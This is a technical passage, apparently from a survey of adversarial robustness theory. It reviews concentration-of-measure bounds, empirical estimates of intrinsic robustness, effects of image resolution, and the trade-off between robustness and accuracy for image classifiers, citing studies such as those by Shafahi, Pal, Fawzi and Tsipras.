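2. Expanding by a further b₂ now starts from more than half the space and misses at most α(b₂).

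How large b₁ and b₂ have to be depends on the space. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂·b²·n) for some constants k₁ and k₂ that don't depend on n. For these, all but a share q of inputs lie within

[√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/q)] / √(k₂·n)

of an error. The theorem as printed puts both logarithms under a single root, but its proof adds two roots, and the printed version is false. With μ and q both at 1% it would promise a distance of 3.96 in the normal example above, where a half-space needs 4.65.

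Spheres, solid balls, cubes and normal distributions all form such families, as do the rotations of n-dimensional space and the orderings of n objects. The definition assumes distances scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart, which is why the perturbation is of order 1/√n. If distance is instead the number of changed values, which can be as high as n, the perturbation is of order √n. For example, if an input consists of 3,072 independent values and the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, then changing at most 169 values (5.5%) is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives an attack that finds these errors in polynomial time for inputs of this kind, provided the error rate is not negligible.

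Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs form a concentrated space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, reviews the expansion argument and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Images made from Gaussian noise

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses an assumption that is more realistic for photographs. It assumes that real images arise as they commonly do in image generators, where a neural network g turns a list of d random numbers, here called a code, into an image. It also assumes that the codes are normally distributed. Any division of the images into classes then also divides the codes, so the isoperimetric inequality for normal data applies directly to the codes.

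What carries the result back to images is the smoothness of g. If g has Lipschitz constant L, moving a code by t moves the image by at most L·t. As long as no label covers more than half the images, at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(ε/L)²/2)

of them change label under some perturbation of length at most ε. For ε = 2L this is 83%. The altered image is itself an output of g, so it looks as natural as the original. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the codes, about √d, and L is 1, then 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. A generator that switches abruptly between cats and dogs has a much larger L, and the theorem may then guarantee nothing of interest.

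The theorem counts a perturbation as successful if it changes the label, even if the new label is correct, so it also applies to perfect classifiers and human observers. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth map from a high-dimensional code. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the proof also works for the set of images a classifier gets wrong. If that set contains 1% of all images, half of all images are within 2.33·L of a misclassified one.

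The same method explains why one perturbation can fool several classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images. For each class, take the set of codes whose images neither classifier puts in that class. If this set has probability at least ½, nearly every code is close to it, and moving there changes both answers. Allowing for disagreement lowers the guaranteed share of images by 2δ. Two classifiers with error rates of 2.5% disagree on at most 5% of images, so for at least 88% of images a single perturbation of length 3L changes both labels. The theorem guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attack designed against one classifier will find it.

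Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with real networks, using a generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a quarter of images change label under a perturbation of at most 10% of a typical image's length. A perturbation of about 0.02% was enough for two standard networks, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The networks were at least 50 times more fragile than the bound requires. Part of the gap comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. When they instead measured perturbations of the code, where smoothness doesn't matter, the bound was only four to six times the measured values.

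### Why random noise rarely finds the errors

In the normal example with a 1% error rate, an attacker who can move each input by up to 2.33 can turn half of all inputs into errors. Random noise of the same length barely changes the error rate, for the same reason as on the sphere. If the error region is a half-space, the noise typically moves a point only 2.33/55 ≈ 0.04 towards or away from it, and the error rate rises from 1% to less than 1.01%.

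Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound for a single input. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ε from the input and the noise is a uniformly random point in a ball of radius r around it, with r at least ε. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and r = 2ε, this is about 10⁻¹⁹². Even noise ten times the length of the attack has at most a one in ten million chance of crossing the boundary.

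They then looked for the same contrast in trained networks. For each image on which an attack could fool the network, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack, and recorded a success if any of them fooled the network. For the first three datasets, they trained networks to tell two classes apart, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. The two ImageNet networks distinguish all 1,000 classes.

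| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled by noise up to 2× as long | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Noise of moderate length rarely causes an error, as the theorem predicts. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the perturbation the attack found would have a combined chance of at most 1 in 5,000 of causing an error on a CIFAR-10 image, but they succeeded on 41% of images. Curved boundaries could account for some of this. The attack also searched along only one gradient direction, so the nearest error was probably closer than the one it found. The noise would then be more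 than ten times as long as the shortest perturbation that causes an error.

This contrast between random noise and attacks depends on a margin between the inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, like the two hemispheres earlier. Typical points lie only about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random step of length r moves a point about r/√n towards or away from it. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so noise of length 0.1 changes the label of about 3% of points in any high dimension. If a fixed gap separates the half-balls, the noise falls short of the boundary as n grows. A classifier can therefore pass every test with random noise because its inputs have some margin, even though that margin is small enough for an attacker to cross.

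For linear regression with normal inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the extra error from making a model robust to almost all random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, but the extra error from making it robust to every perturbation does not. Real networks are probably sensitive to more than one direction in input space. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in subspaces of increasing dimension around test images and found that the distance rose with each added dimension, with the largest increases over the first few.

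### What errors under noise reveal

Large enough random noise causes mistakes, and the rate of those mistakes indicates how close the nearest error is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates this distance for a flat boundary. If normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to each value of an image and the classifier then errs with probability μ, the nearest error is exactly −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy images are about 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far.

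Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest adversarial example. For most images, the distance to that example was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were somewhat farther away than predicted. For these clean images, the formula is only an empirical fit.

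The isoperimetric inequality applies to the noisy images because they are normally distributed around the original, however photographs themselves are distributed. It follows that the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate under that noise. All five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so they could move errors much farther from noisy images only by making fewer mistakes under noise.

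A network for handwritten digits was an exception. Adversarial training had made it robust to small ℓ∞ changes, but under strong noise its accuracy was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round pixel values towards black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken showed no improvement under noise either, and Ford and colleagues suggest testing with noise as a quick check on new defences.

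Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, whereas Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in vulnerability and a large loss of accuracy. Their different measures may explain some of this disagreement. Sutton and colleagues counted the images on which an attack could fool the classifier with an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 5, and this count can stay the same even when the errors move farther from the images.

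### How few errors would be enough

The error-region theorems apply only to classifiers that make errors. To keep most inputs far from an error, such a classifier's error rate has to fall exponentially as the dimension grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if it falls more slowly in a normal Lévy family, the perturbation needed to reach an error shrinks to zero relative to the typical distance between inputs. For normally distributed inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the error rate must be below about 1.5 in 100 million for half of the inputs to be farther from an error than 10% of their typical length. For the 150,528 dimensions of a 224×224 colour image, it must be below about 10⁻³²⁹, which is too low for any test set to confirm.

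A classifier can reach zero error on the concentric spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simple network on unlimited fresh points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range and it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that needs only a modest number of points and uses the distances between them. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one, and a small perturbation can't remove that difference.

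Ordinary training can move away from such a solution even when it starts there. Gilmer and colleagues set the simple network's coefficients to correct values and continued training. The average loss kept falling, since more confident answers on typical points reduce it, but within 1,000 steps some coefficients had left the correct range and the adversarial examples had returned.

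## Why real data escape the geometric theorems

In the theorems for the sphere and the cube, the share of safe inputs is at most a small factor multiplied by V, the peak density of the class relative to the uniform density. The factor shrinks exponentially as the dimension n grows, but V can grow exponentially too. On the sphere with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.3 in ten million. Once V exceeds about 7.4 million, the bound is above 1 and no longer excludes any classifier, however robust. About 0.5% of extra density per dimension is enough to reach that threshold, because 1.00516 raised to the power 3,072 is about 7.4 million.

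A small change to the two hemispheres has this effect. The change leaves a band 0.1 wide empty on each side of the equator and spreads each class evenly over the rest of its hemisphere. On a globe, the empty region would take up 10% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions it takes up almost the whole sphere, and each class keeps only about one part in 70 million, so V is about 70 million. The classifier that answers by hemisphere labels every input correctly and now withstands every change shorter than 0.1, whereas on the full hemispheres it was vulnerable on almost every input.

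A class can be vulnerable even when the bound is empty. In the cube theorem with n = 3,072 and ε = 1, the bound becomes empty at a peak density U of 145. A class has that density if it evenly fills a slightly smaller cube, with every value between 0 and 0.9984. But shrinking the full cube to that size moves no point by more than 0.09. For any classifier that gives the class at most half the full cube, the original proof therefore still works at a budget of 1.09, and at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable. Peak density alone doesn't determine robustness, and the two classes on the sphere were protected by the gap between them.

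### Copying pixels

In the cube theorem, the change required per value shrinks as n grows, which suggests that larger images might be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They enlarged each image by replacing every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the image has 3,136 dimensions instead of 784 but contains no new information.

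Their theorem states that if every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within ℓ2 distance ε for at least a share p of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share. The converse also holds.

A classifier for small images can be converted into an equally robust one for enlarged copies, in which each pixel becomes a b × b block, and vice versa. To label an enlarged image, we can average each block and pass the result to the small-image classifier. Averaging divides the norm of any change by at least b, so a change of norm bε to the enlarged image changes the averages by at most ε. To label a small image, we can enlarge it and use the large-image classifier. A change of norm ε then becomes one of norm exactly bε. Since enlarging also multiplies the image's norm by b, the attacker needs the same change relative to the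 image, and the same mean-square change per value, at every size.

Shafahi and colleagues found, however, that without adversarial training, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than networks for the originals. The theorem shows that enlarging the digits had not changed the limit, so they attributed the difference to the training. With adversarial training, the results followed the theorem. The curve of successful attacks against ε was twice as wide at 56×56 as at 28×28, and its width doubled again at 112×112.

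Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and whose photographs have about as many dimensions (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the data. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in digits than in photographs, so the digits occupy a smaller part of the cube and have a higher peak density. They suggest that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions. The comparison can't establish this, because it measures only the robustness that each training method achieved, and CIFAR-10 might be harder to learn.

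Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so the limit for them is also unknown. Shafahi and colleagues still suspect that it is worse for complex images than intuition suggests.

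### Small volume and separation

A single sharp spike makes a class's peak density very high even if the rest of the class is widely spread. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) uses volume instead of peak density. A distribution is localized at rate a if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−an), where C is a constant. The paper's first theorem applies to inputs in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier is correct on at least 1 − δ of inputs under every ℓ2 change of up to ε, then at least one class is localized at rate ε.

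The proof starts from a class k on which the classifier's error under attack is at most δ. Such a class must exist because the average of this error over all classes is at most δ.

1. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k, and let its core be the points that stay in A under every move of up to ε. An input from class k resists attack only if it lies in the core, so the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
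2. Expanding the core by ε gives a set that still fits inside A.
3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits how little a set can grow when it expands. The nth root of the new volume is at least the nth root of the old volume plus the nth root of the volume of the added ball. With B for the unit ball, Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n).
4. Since A lies inside B, its volume is no larger than B's. Putting Vol(A) in place of Vol(B) and rearranging gives Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^n · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−εn) · Vol(A).

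For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the core makes up less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of the region around it. If the classes are equally common, the same argument applies to all of them, with δ multiplied by the number of classes.

The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The proof assumes that the data lie farther from the surface of the unit ball than an attacker can move, so that no perturbation leaves the ball. This assumption alone confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has (1 − ε)^n of the unit ball's volume, so the data are localized at rate ε whether or not a robust classifier exists. The proof adds that the class has to fit into a tiny part of A, the region that carries its own label.

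Even that can be a weak requirement. If 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that labels every picture "dog" has a 5% error rate, and no attack can raise it. Its region A is the whole ball, so the theorem requires nothing of the dog pictures beyond what the edge condition already implies. Pal and colleagues mention this case and point out that some barely localized data still allow a very robust classifier.

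Localization is not sufficient either. If two classes occupy the same tiny set, no classifier can be accurate. Robustness can also fail when the classes don't overlap. For example, data spread evenly through a ball of radius 0.9 inside the unit ball are localized, but if the two classes are the halves of that ball, almost every input lies close to the boundary between them.

Their second theorem therefore adds a separation condition. It requires each class k to have a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of another class's set. The classifier then gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where the expansions of two classes overlap. Under attack, it errs on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs. If the sets are more than 2ε apart, γ is zero. The proof relies on this separation and never uses the volumes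 of the sets.

Pal and colleagues illustrate this on the sphere. Class 1 occupies a cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, with density proportional to 1/sin^(n−2) of the distance from P. The density is infinite at P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee. The density also cancels the growth in surface area away from P, so every distance between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the classifier's boundary is the edge of the cap. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.02 can reach the edge from a fifth of class 1 but from practically none of class 2, since nearly all of class 2 lies about a quarter turn from P.

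If an adversary can change inputs by up to 0.1, every input in class 1 is vulnerable, so the classifier is robust only to small changes. The example works better if class 2 clusters around the opposite pole and stays in that hemisphere. The classes are then at least 1.47 apart, and a classifier with its boundary halfway between them is robust to any change of up to 0.73.

These results show that a robust classifier exists, but they give no general algorithm for finding one from data. To build the classifier in the second theorem, an engineer would need to know the sets S_k. Pal and colleagues give an algorithm for one special case, in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional flat subspace. The algorithm selects a few training images that fit the input and takes their majority label. On handwritten digits it withstood perturbations that fooled a standard certified defence, but those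 perturbations came from the region where the new method has a guarantee. The method also assumes that the training images are clean and lie exactly on the subspaces, which may not be true of real data.

### Measuring how fast error regions expand

The error-region theorems depend on a different property of the data, which is how quickly a set of given probability grows when it expands. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated this from samples in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They looked for a set that contains at least a share α of the images and whose ε-expansion contains as few images as possible. A classifier that made mistakes exactly on that set would have an error rate of α and the highest robust accuracy possible at that error rate.

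Nobody can search every set, and a very flexible family of sets will overfit the sample. When the researchers tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on training and test images differed widely. For ℓ∞ distance they used boxes instead. Their algorithm finds the densest clusters of images, covers each with a box, and takes everything outside the boxes as the error region, because an error region near a dense cluster would take in the whole cluster as it expanded. The estimate is the share of separate test images inside the expanded region. As the numbers of boxes and images grow together, the best set of this kind converges to the true optimum, though the search may not find it.

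On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that contained 5.9% of test images before expansion and 18.1% after expansion by 8/255. To compare fairly with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, they then looked for a region closer to that network's ordinary error rate of 12.7%. This region grew from 14.2% to 29.2% of images, whereas attacks on the network succeeded on 53.0%. On handwritten digits the gap was small, with 8.3% for the expanded region and 10.7% for the attacks, which suggested that the network there was close to the limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

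Any region the search finds gives only an upper estimate of the smallest possible expansion, because another region might expand less. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found regions that expand much less by using half-spaces, which expand the slowest for normally distributed data and remain half-spaces when they expand. The method searches for directions in which images vary a lot compared with how far an attacker can push them.

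Both methods were tested on normally distributed data with 784 dimensions, for which the answer is known. A region containing 50% of the probability (α) covers at least 84.13% after expanding by one standard deviation (ε). The half-space method gave 84.18%, but the box method found only regions that expanded to cover everything. The table shows the share of real test images in each region before and after expansion.

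| Images and ℓ∞ budget | 2019 estimate (boxes) | 2021 estimate (half-spaces) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 0.3 | 6.1% → 17.5% | 5.2% → 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |

By the later estimate, a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of about 5% could have a robust accuracy of over 93% at 8/255, and the digit network that had seemed close to its limit was far from it. Prescott and colleagues take this as strong evidence that concentration of measure is not the main cause of vulnerability on these image sets. They say their hypothetical classifier, which is wrong everywhere inside the half-space and right everywhere outside it, may or may not be learnable.

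Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that searching for the slowest-growing error region yields an unrealistic classifier because the search ignores the labels. In their example, two classes form overlapping normal distributions. The slowest-growing error region lies far out on the outer side of one distribution, where every input plainly belongs to the same class, whereas a sensible classifier would make its mistakes between the two.

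Zhang and Evans require the error region to consist of images that people find ambiguous. They define an image's uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If the official label is "cat" and 90% of people call the picture a cat while 10% call it a dog, the uncertainty is 0.2. At an even split it is 1. Using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with labels from many people per image, they found that the errors of leading networks fall on unusually uncertain images. When they restricted the search to regions of similar uncertainty, the estimated limits on robust accuracy were much lower than earlier estimates made without this restriction.

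The restricted estimate limits only classifiers that err in the same kinds of places as current networks, so it doesn't show that every classifier must be vulnerable. But it makes the 93% figure a poor guide to what ordinary training could achieve, and it suggests that part of the explanation, rather than being geometric, is that some images have no clear correct label.

### How little of the cube an image class occupies

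These estimates come from small images, so they can't show what happens as the resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization at several resolutions, using their collections of seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. For each class they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions that best describe how its images vary. They then drew the smallest box, aligned with those directions, that contained every image in the class. The localization rate is

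λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ), where λ is the rate. For seeds at 32×32, the average rate was 0.80, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.45, compared with 1 for the full cube. At 96×96, the rate was 2.91 and the geometric mean was 0.054.

| Images | Average class, 32×32 | Average class, 96×96 | Whole collection, 32×32 | Whole collection, 96×96 |
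|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

If a class lies inside such a box, its peak density is at least exp(λn), and the cube theorem guarantees nothing unless the mean-square change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. For an average seed class at 32×32, λ is 0.80, so the threshold is about 0.25, which is a root-mean-square change of half the brightness range. The successful attacks in the same study typically had mean-square changes between one in ten thousand and one in a million, far too small for the theorem to guarantee.

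The exact rates are less reliable. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless the class has more images than dimensions, and a 96×96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, while each seed class has 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enlarged each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the photographs. They describe this as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. The volume of the box therefore depends partly on which alterations they chose, and a new photograph of the same kind of seed might fall outside the box.

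Most of the localization is also unrelated to the classes. For the AI-generated pictures at 96×96, the whole collection has a rate of 2.46, nearly as high as the 2.70 of an average class. Photographs of any kind occupy a tiny part of the cube because neighbouring pixels are alike, and this similarity increases with resolution. In the extreme case, copying pixels flattens the box completely and makes λ infinite, but doesn't change the limit on robustness. A rising rate therefore removes the theorem's assumption without showing that a robust classifier has become easier to find. Showing that would require assessing the separation between classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable for real image distributions.

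### Attacks on 192 networks

They instead tested what attackers can do in practice. They trained four network designs on each of the three collections at four resolutions, from 64×64 to 400×400. Each design had four versions, making 192 networks in total: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG compression of the input, and with an AI denoiser applied to the input. For each network, they recorded the mean-square change per value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

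Attacks got easier as the resolution rose. From 64×64 to 400×400, the mean-square change required to attack the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 to over 20. The total ℓ2 distance still grew, because a 400×400 image has 39 times as many values. The last row gives the result expected from pixel copying for the same increase in side length.

| Images and network | Mean-square change fell by | ℓ2 distance at 64×64 | ℓ2 distance at 400×400 | ℓ2 distance grew by |
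|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, most robust network | 15× | 2.86 | 4.55 | 1.6× |
| Food, most robust network | 5.6× | 1.97 | 5.21 | 2.6× |
| AI-generated pictures, most robust network | 22× | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.3× |
| Seeds, undefended CLIP | 10× | 0.15 | 0.29 | 2.0× |
| Pixel copying | no change | – | – | 6.25× |

The CLIP network is a frozen OpenAI image encoder with a small classifier trained on top. On seeds, its total distance about doubled, whereas an unchanged limit would have allowed it to grow 6.25 times.

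The averaging argument applies here too. One could shrink each 400×400 seed image to 64×64 by averaging, then classify it with the 64×64 network. Fooling this combination would take an ℓ2 change of about 0.91, three times the measured 0.29. (The study shrank its images by interpolation, which differs slightly from averaging.) A 400×400 classifier can therefore require as much change per value as the 64×64 one, so the extra dimensions did not force the decline.

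Using smaller images would reduce accuracy, since the networks for small images usually made more mistakes on unaltered images. Part of the decline in robustness may come from networks relying on fine detail, which raises accuracy but is easy to alter. The decline was steepest for AI-generated pictures, where the task is to identify the generator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a classifier depends on weak cues.

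CLIP resizes every input to 224×224, so its encoder always receives the same number of values. But an attacker has more possible changes to choose from when the original image is larger. A change to a 64×64 image reaches the encoder only as a smooth, enlarged pattern, while a change to a 400×400 image can carry much finer detail. This extra freedom probably accounts for some of the decline.

Training also made a larger difference than resolution in some cases. On 400×400 food images, adversarial training raised the mean-square change needed to fool a ResNet50 by a factor of 33. Increasing the resolution from 64×64 to 400×400 lowered the change needed to fool the adversarially trained version by a factor of 5.6. A limit set by the data would be the same for both versions, so the undefended network was far below it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the remaining trend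 comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

### Human vision

Human vision is a more direct reason to doubt that robust classifiers of photographs are impossible. Pal and colleagues treat it as a classifier with very good, though imperfect, robust accuracy against small ℓ2 changes. Shafahi and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 10 to illustrate attacks on a ResNet50 network, which is a root-mean-square change of 6.6/255 in a 224×224 colour image. If people's labels stay the same under every such change, the same reasoning as for smaller budgets gives a peak density of at least 10¹³⁸. This is only 0.2% of extra density for each of the 150,528 dimensions, so human robustness is easily compatible with the theorem.

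The error-region theorems seem harder to reconcile with human vision, because people make mistakes. Pal and colleagues give the example of a badly written 5 that looks like a 6. If the data were concentrated, a small share of such errors would put an error close to almost every digit. Yet a clearly written 5 still looks like a 5 after any small change. Human errors seem to cluster around ambiguous images, far from typical ones, which is possible only if the data lack the concentration those theorems assume.

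The evidence for human robustness is weaker than the evidence for a network's. An attacker can compute a network's gradient and search for its worst input, but no one can do this with a person. Experimenters can test people with random noise or images designed to fool machines, but resistance to those proves little, just as a network's resistance to random noise proves little. *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans*, a 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues, found that some images designed to fool machines also mislead people who see them only briefly. Pal and colleagues cite it to qualify their claim about people. Those images were designed without access to anyone's brain, so a search aimed at one particular person might find smaller changes that work.

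## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Even if a robust classifier of photographs exists, it may make more mistakes on unmodified photographs than an ordinary one does. Trained networks show this pattern. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ordinary network labelled 92.2% of test images correctly, but none under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% and lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 79.6%. A better training method might avoid this loss, or the data might make it unavoidable, as Tsipras and colleagues proved is the case for some data.

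### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 2η.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900 = 0.033, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 towards the other class, which is only a fifth of a feature's standard deviation, the mean of the average moves to −0.1y and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier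 that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 can't turn 1 into −1.

The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine the strong feature with the weak ones. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p). The proof uses one attack, which shifts each weak feature by 2η against the label and leaves the strong feature x₁ unchanged. After the shift, the weak features have exactly the distribution they normally have in the other class.

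1. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs where x₁ agrees with the label, and B its error rate on those where x₁ disagrees. The standard error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ.
2. Take an attacked input with label +1 and x₁ = +1. The classifier can't tell it from an unmodified input with label −1 and x₁ = +1. The answer "+1" is right for the attacked input and wrong for the unmodified one. Averaged over both labels, the classifier therefore gets attacked inputs of this kind right with probability B.
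3. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs where x₁ disagrees with the label right with probability A. Its accuracy under this attack is pB + (1 − p)A.
4. Since p is at least ½, that is no more than p/(1 − p) times the standard error, and so no more than pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% standard accuracy and reaches the limit of 95% robust accuracy. A classifier that follows x₁ on a random fifth of inputs and the weak average on the rest falls in between, with about 98.9% standard accuracy and 19% robust accuracy.

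More training data would not help, because the theorem also applies to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. The trade-off arises because the classes overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and a normal distribution gives every range of values some probability, so either class can produce any given input. The Bayes classifier, which weighs all 901 features by their reliability, is right about 99.95% of the time, but the attack cuts its accuracy to 0.6% or less. On these data, any classifier with accuracy much above 95% must have adversarial examples, but a less accurate one can avoid them.

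### Standard error and boundary error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that a permitted perturbation can push across its decision boundary. In the example with 900 weak features, the averaging classifier has a standard error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.73%. The classifier that uses only x₁ has a standard error of 5% and no boundary error.

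The split holds for any classifier and any data, so it doesn't imply a conflict between the two parts. It does show what ordinary training leaves out, since that training is designed to reduce only the standard error. The same paper introduced TRADES, a training method that adds a penalty for the largest change in the network's output that a permitted perturbation can cause. The penalty pushes the boundary away from the data, and its weight determines how much standard accuracy the training may give up to do so.

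Robustness conflicts with accuracy only if every decision boundary with low error on unperturbed inputs must pass through regions where inputs are common. If an empty gap separates the classes, the boundary can run through it.

### Measuring the gap between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image data have such a gap. They call data r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Like the separation condition of Pal and colleagues, r-separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues use one that assigns each input to the class that can produce the point nearest to it.

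If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input can be both accurate and robust. Moving an input by a distance s leaves it at most s from its own class and at least 2r − s from every other class, so the answer stays correct whenever s is less than r. The distances divided by r have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so the classifier rounds a function that changes slowly.

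Yang and colleagues checked whether real images satisfy the condition by finding the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. The last column of the table gives half the smaller distance divided by the perturbation budget. Where this ratio exceeds 1, some classifier labels every training image correctly under every permitted perturbation.

| Images | Budget ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Half the smaller distance ÷ ε |
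|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Animals (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues left out a few images from the last two collections that were extremely noisy or appeared twice with different labels. No classifier can get both copies right. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy results from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

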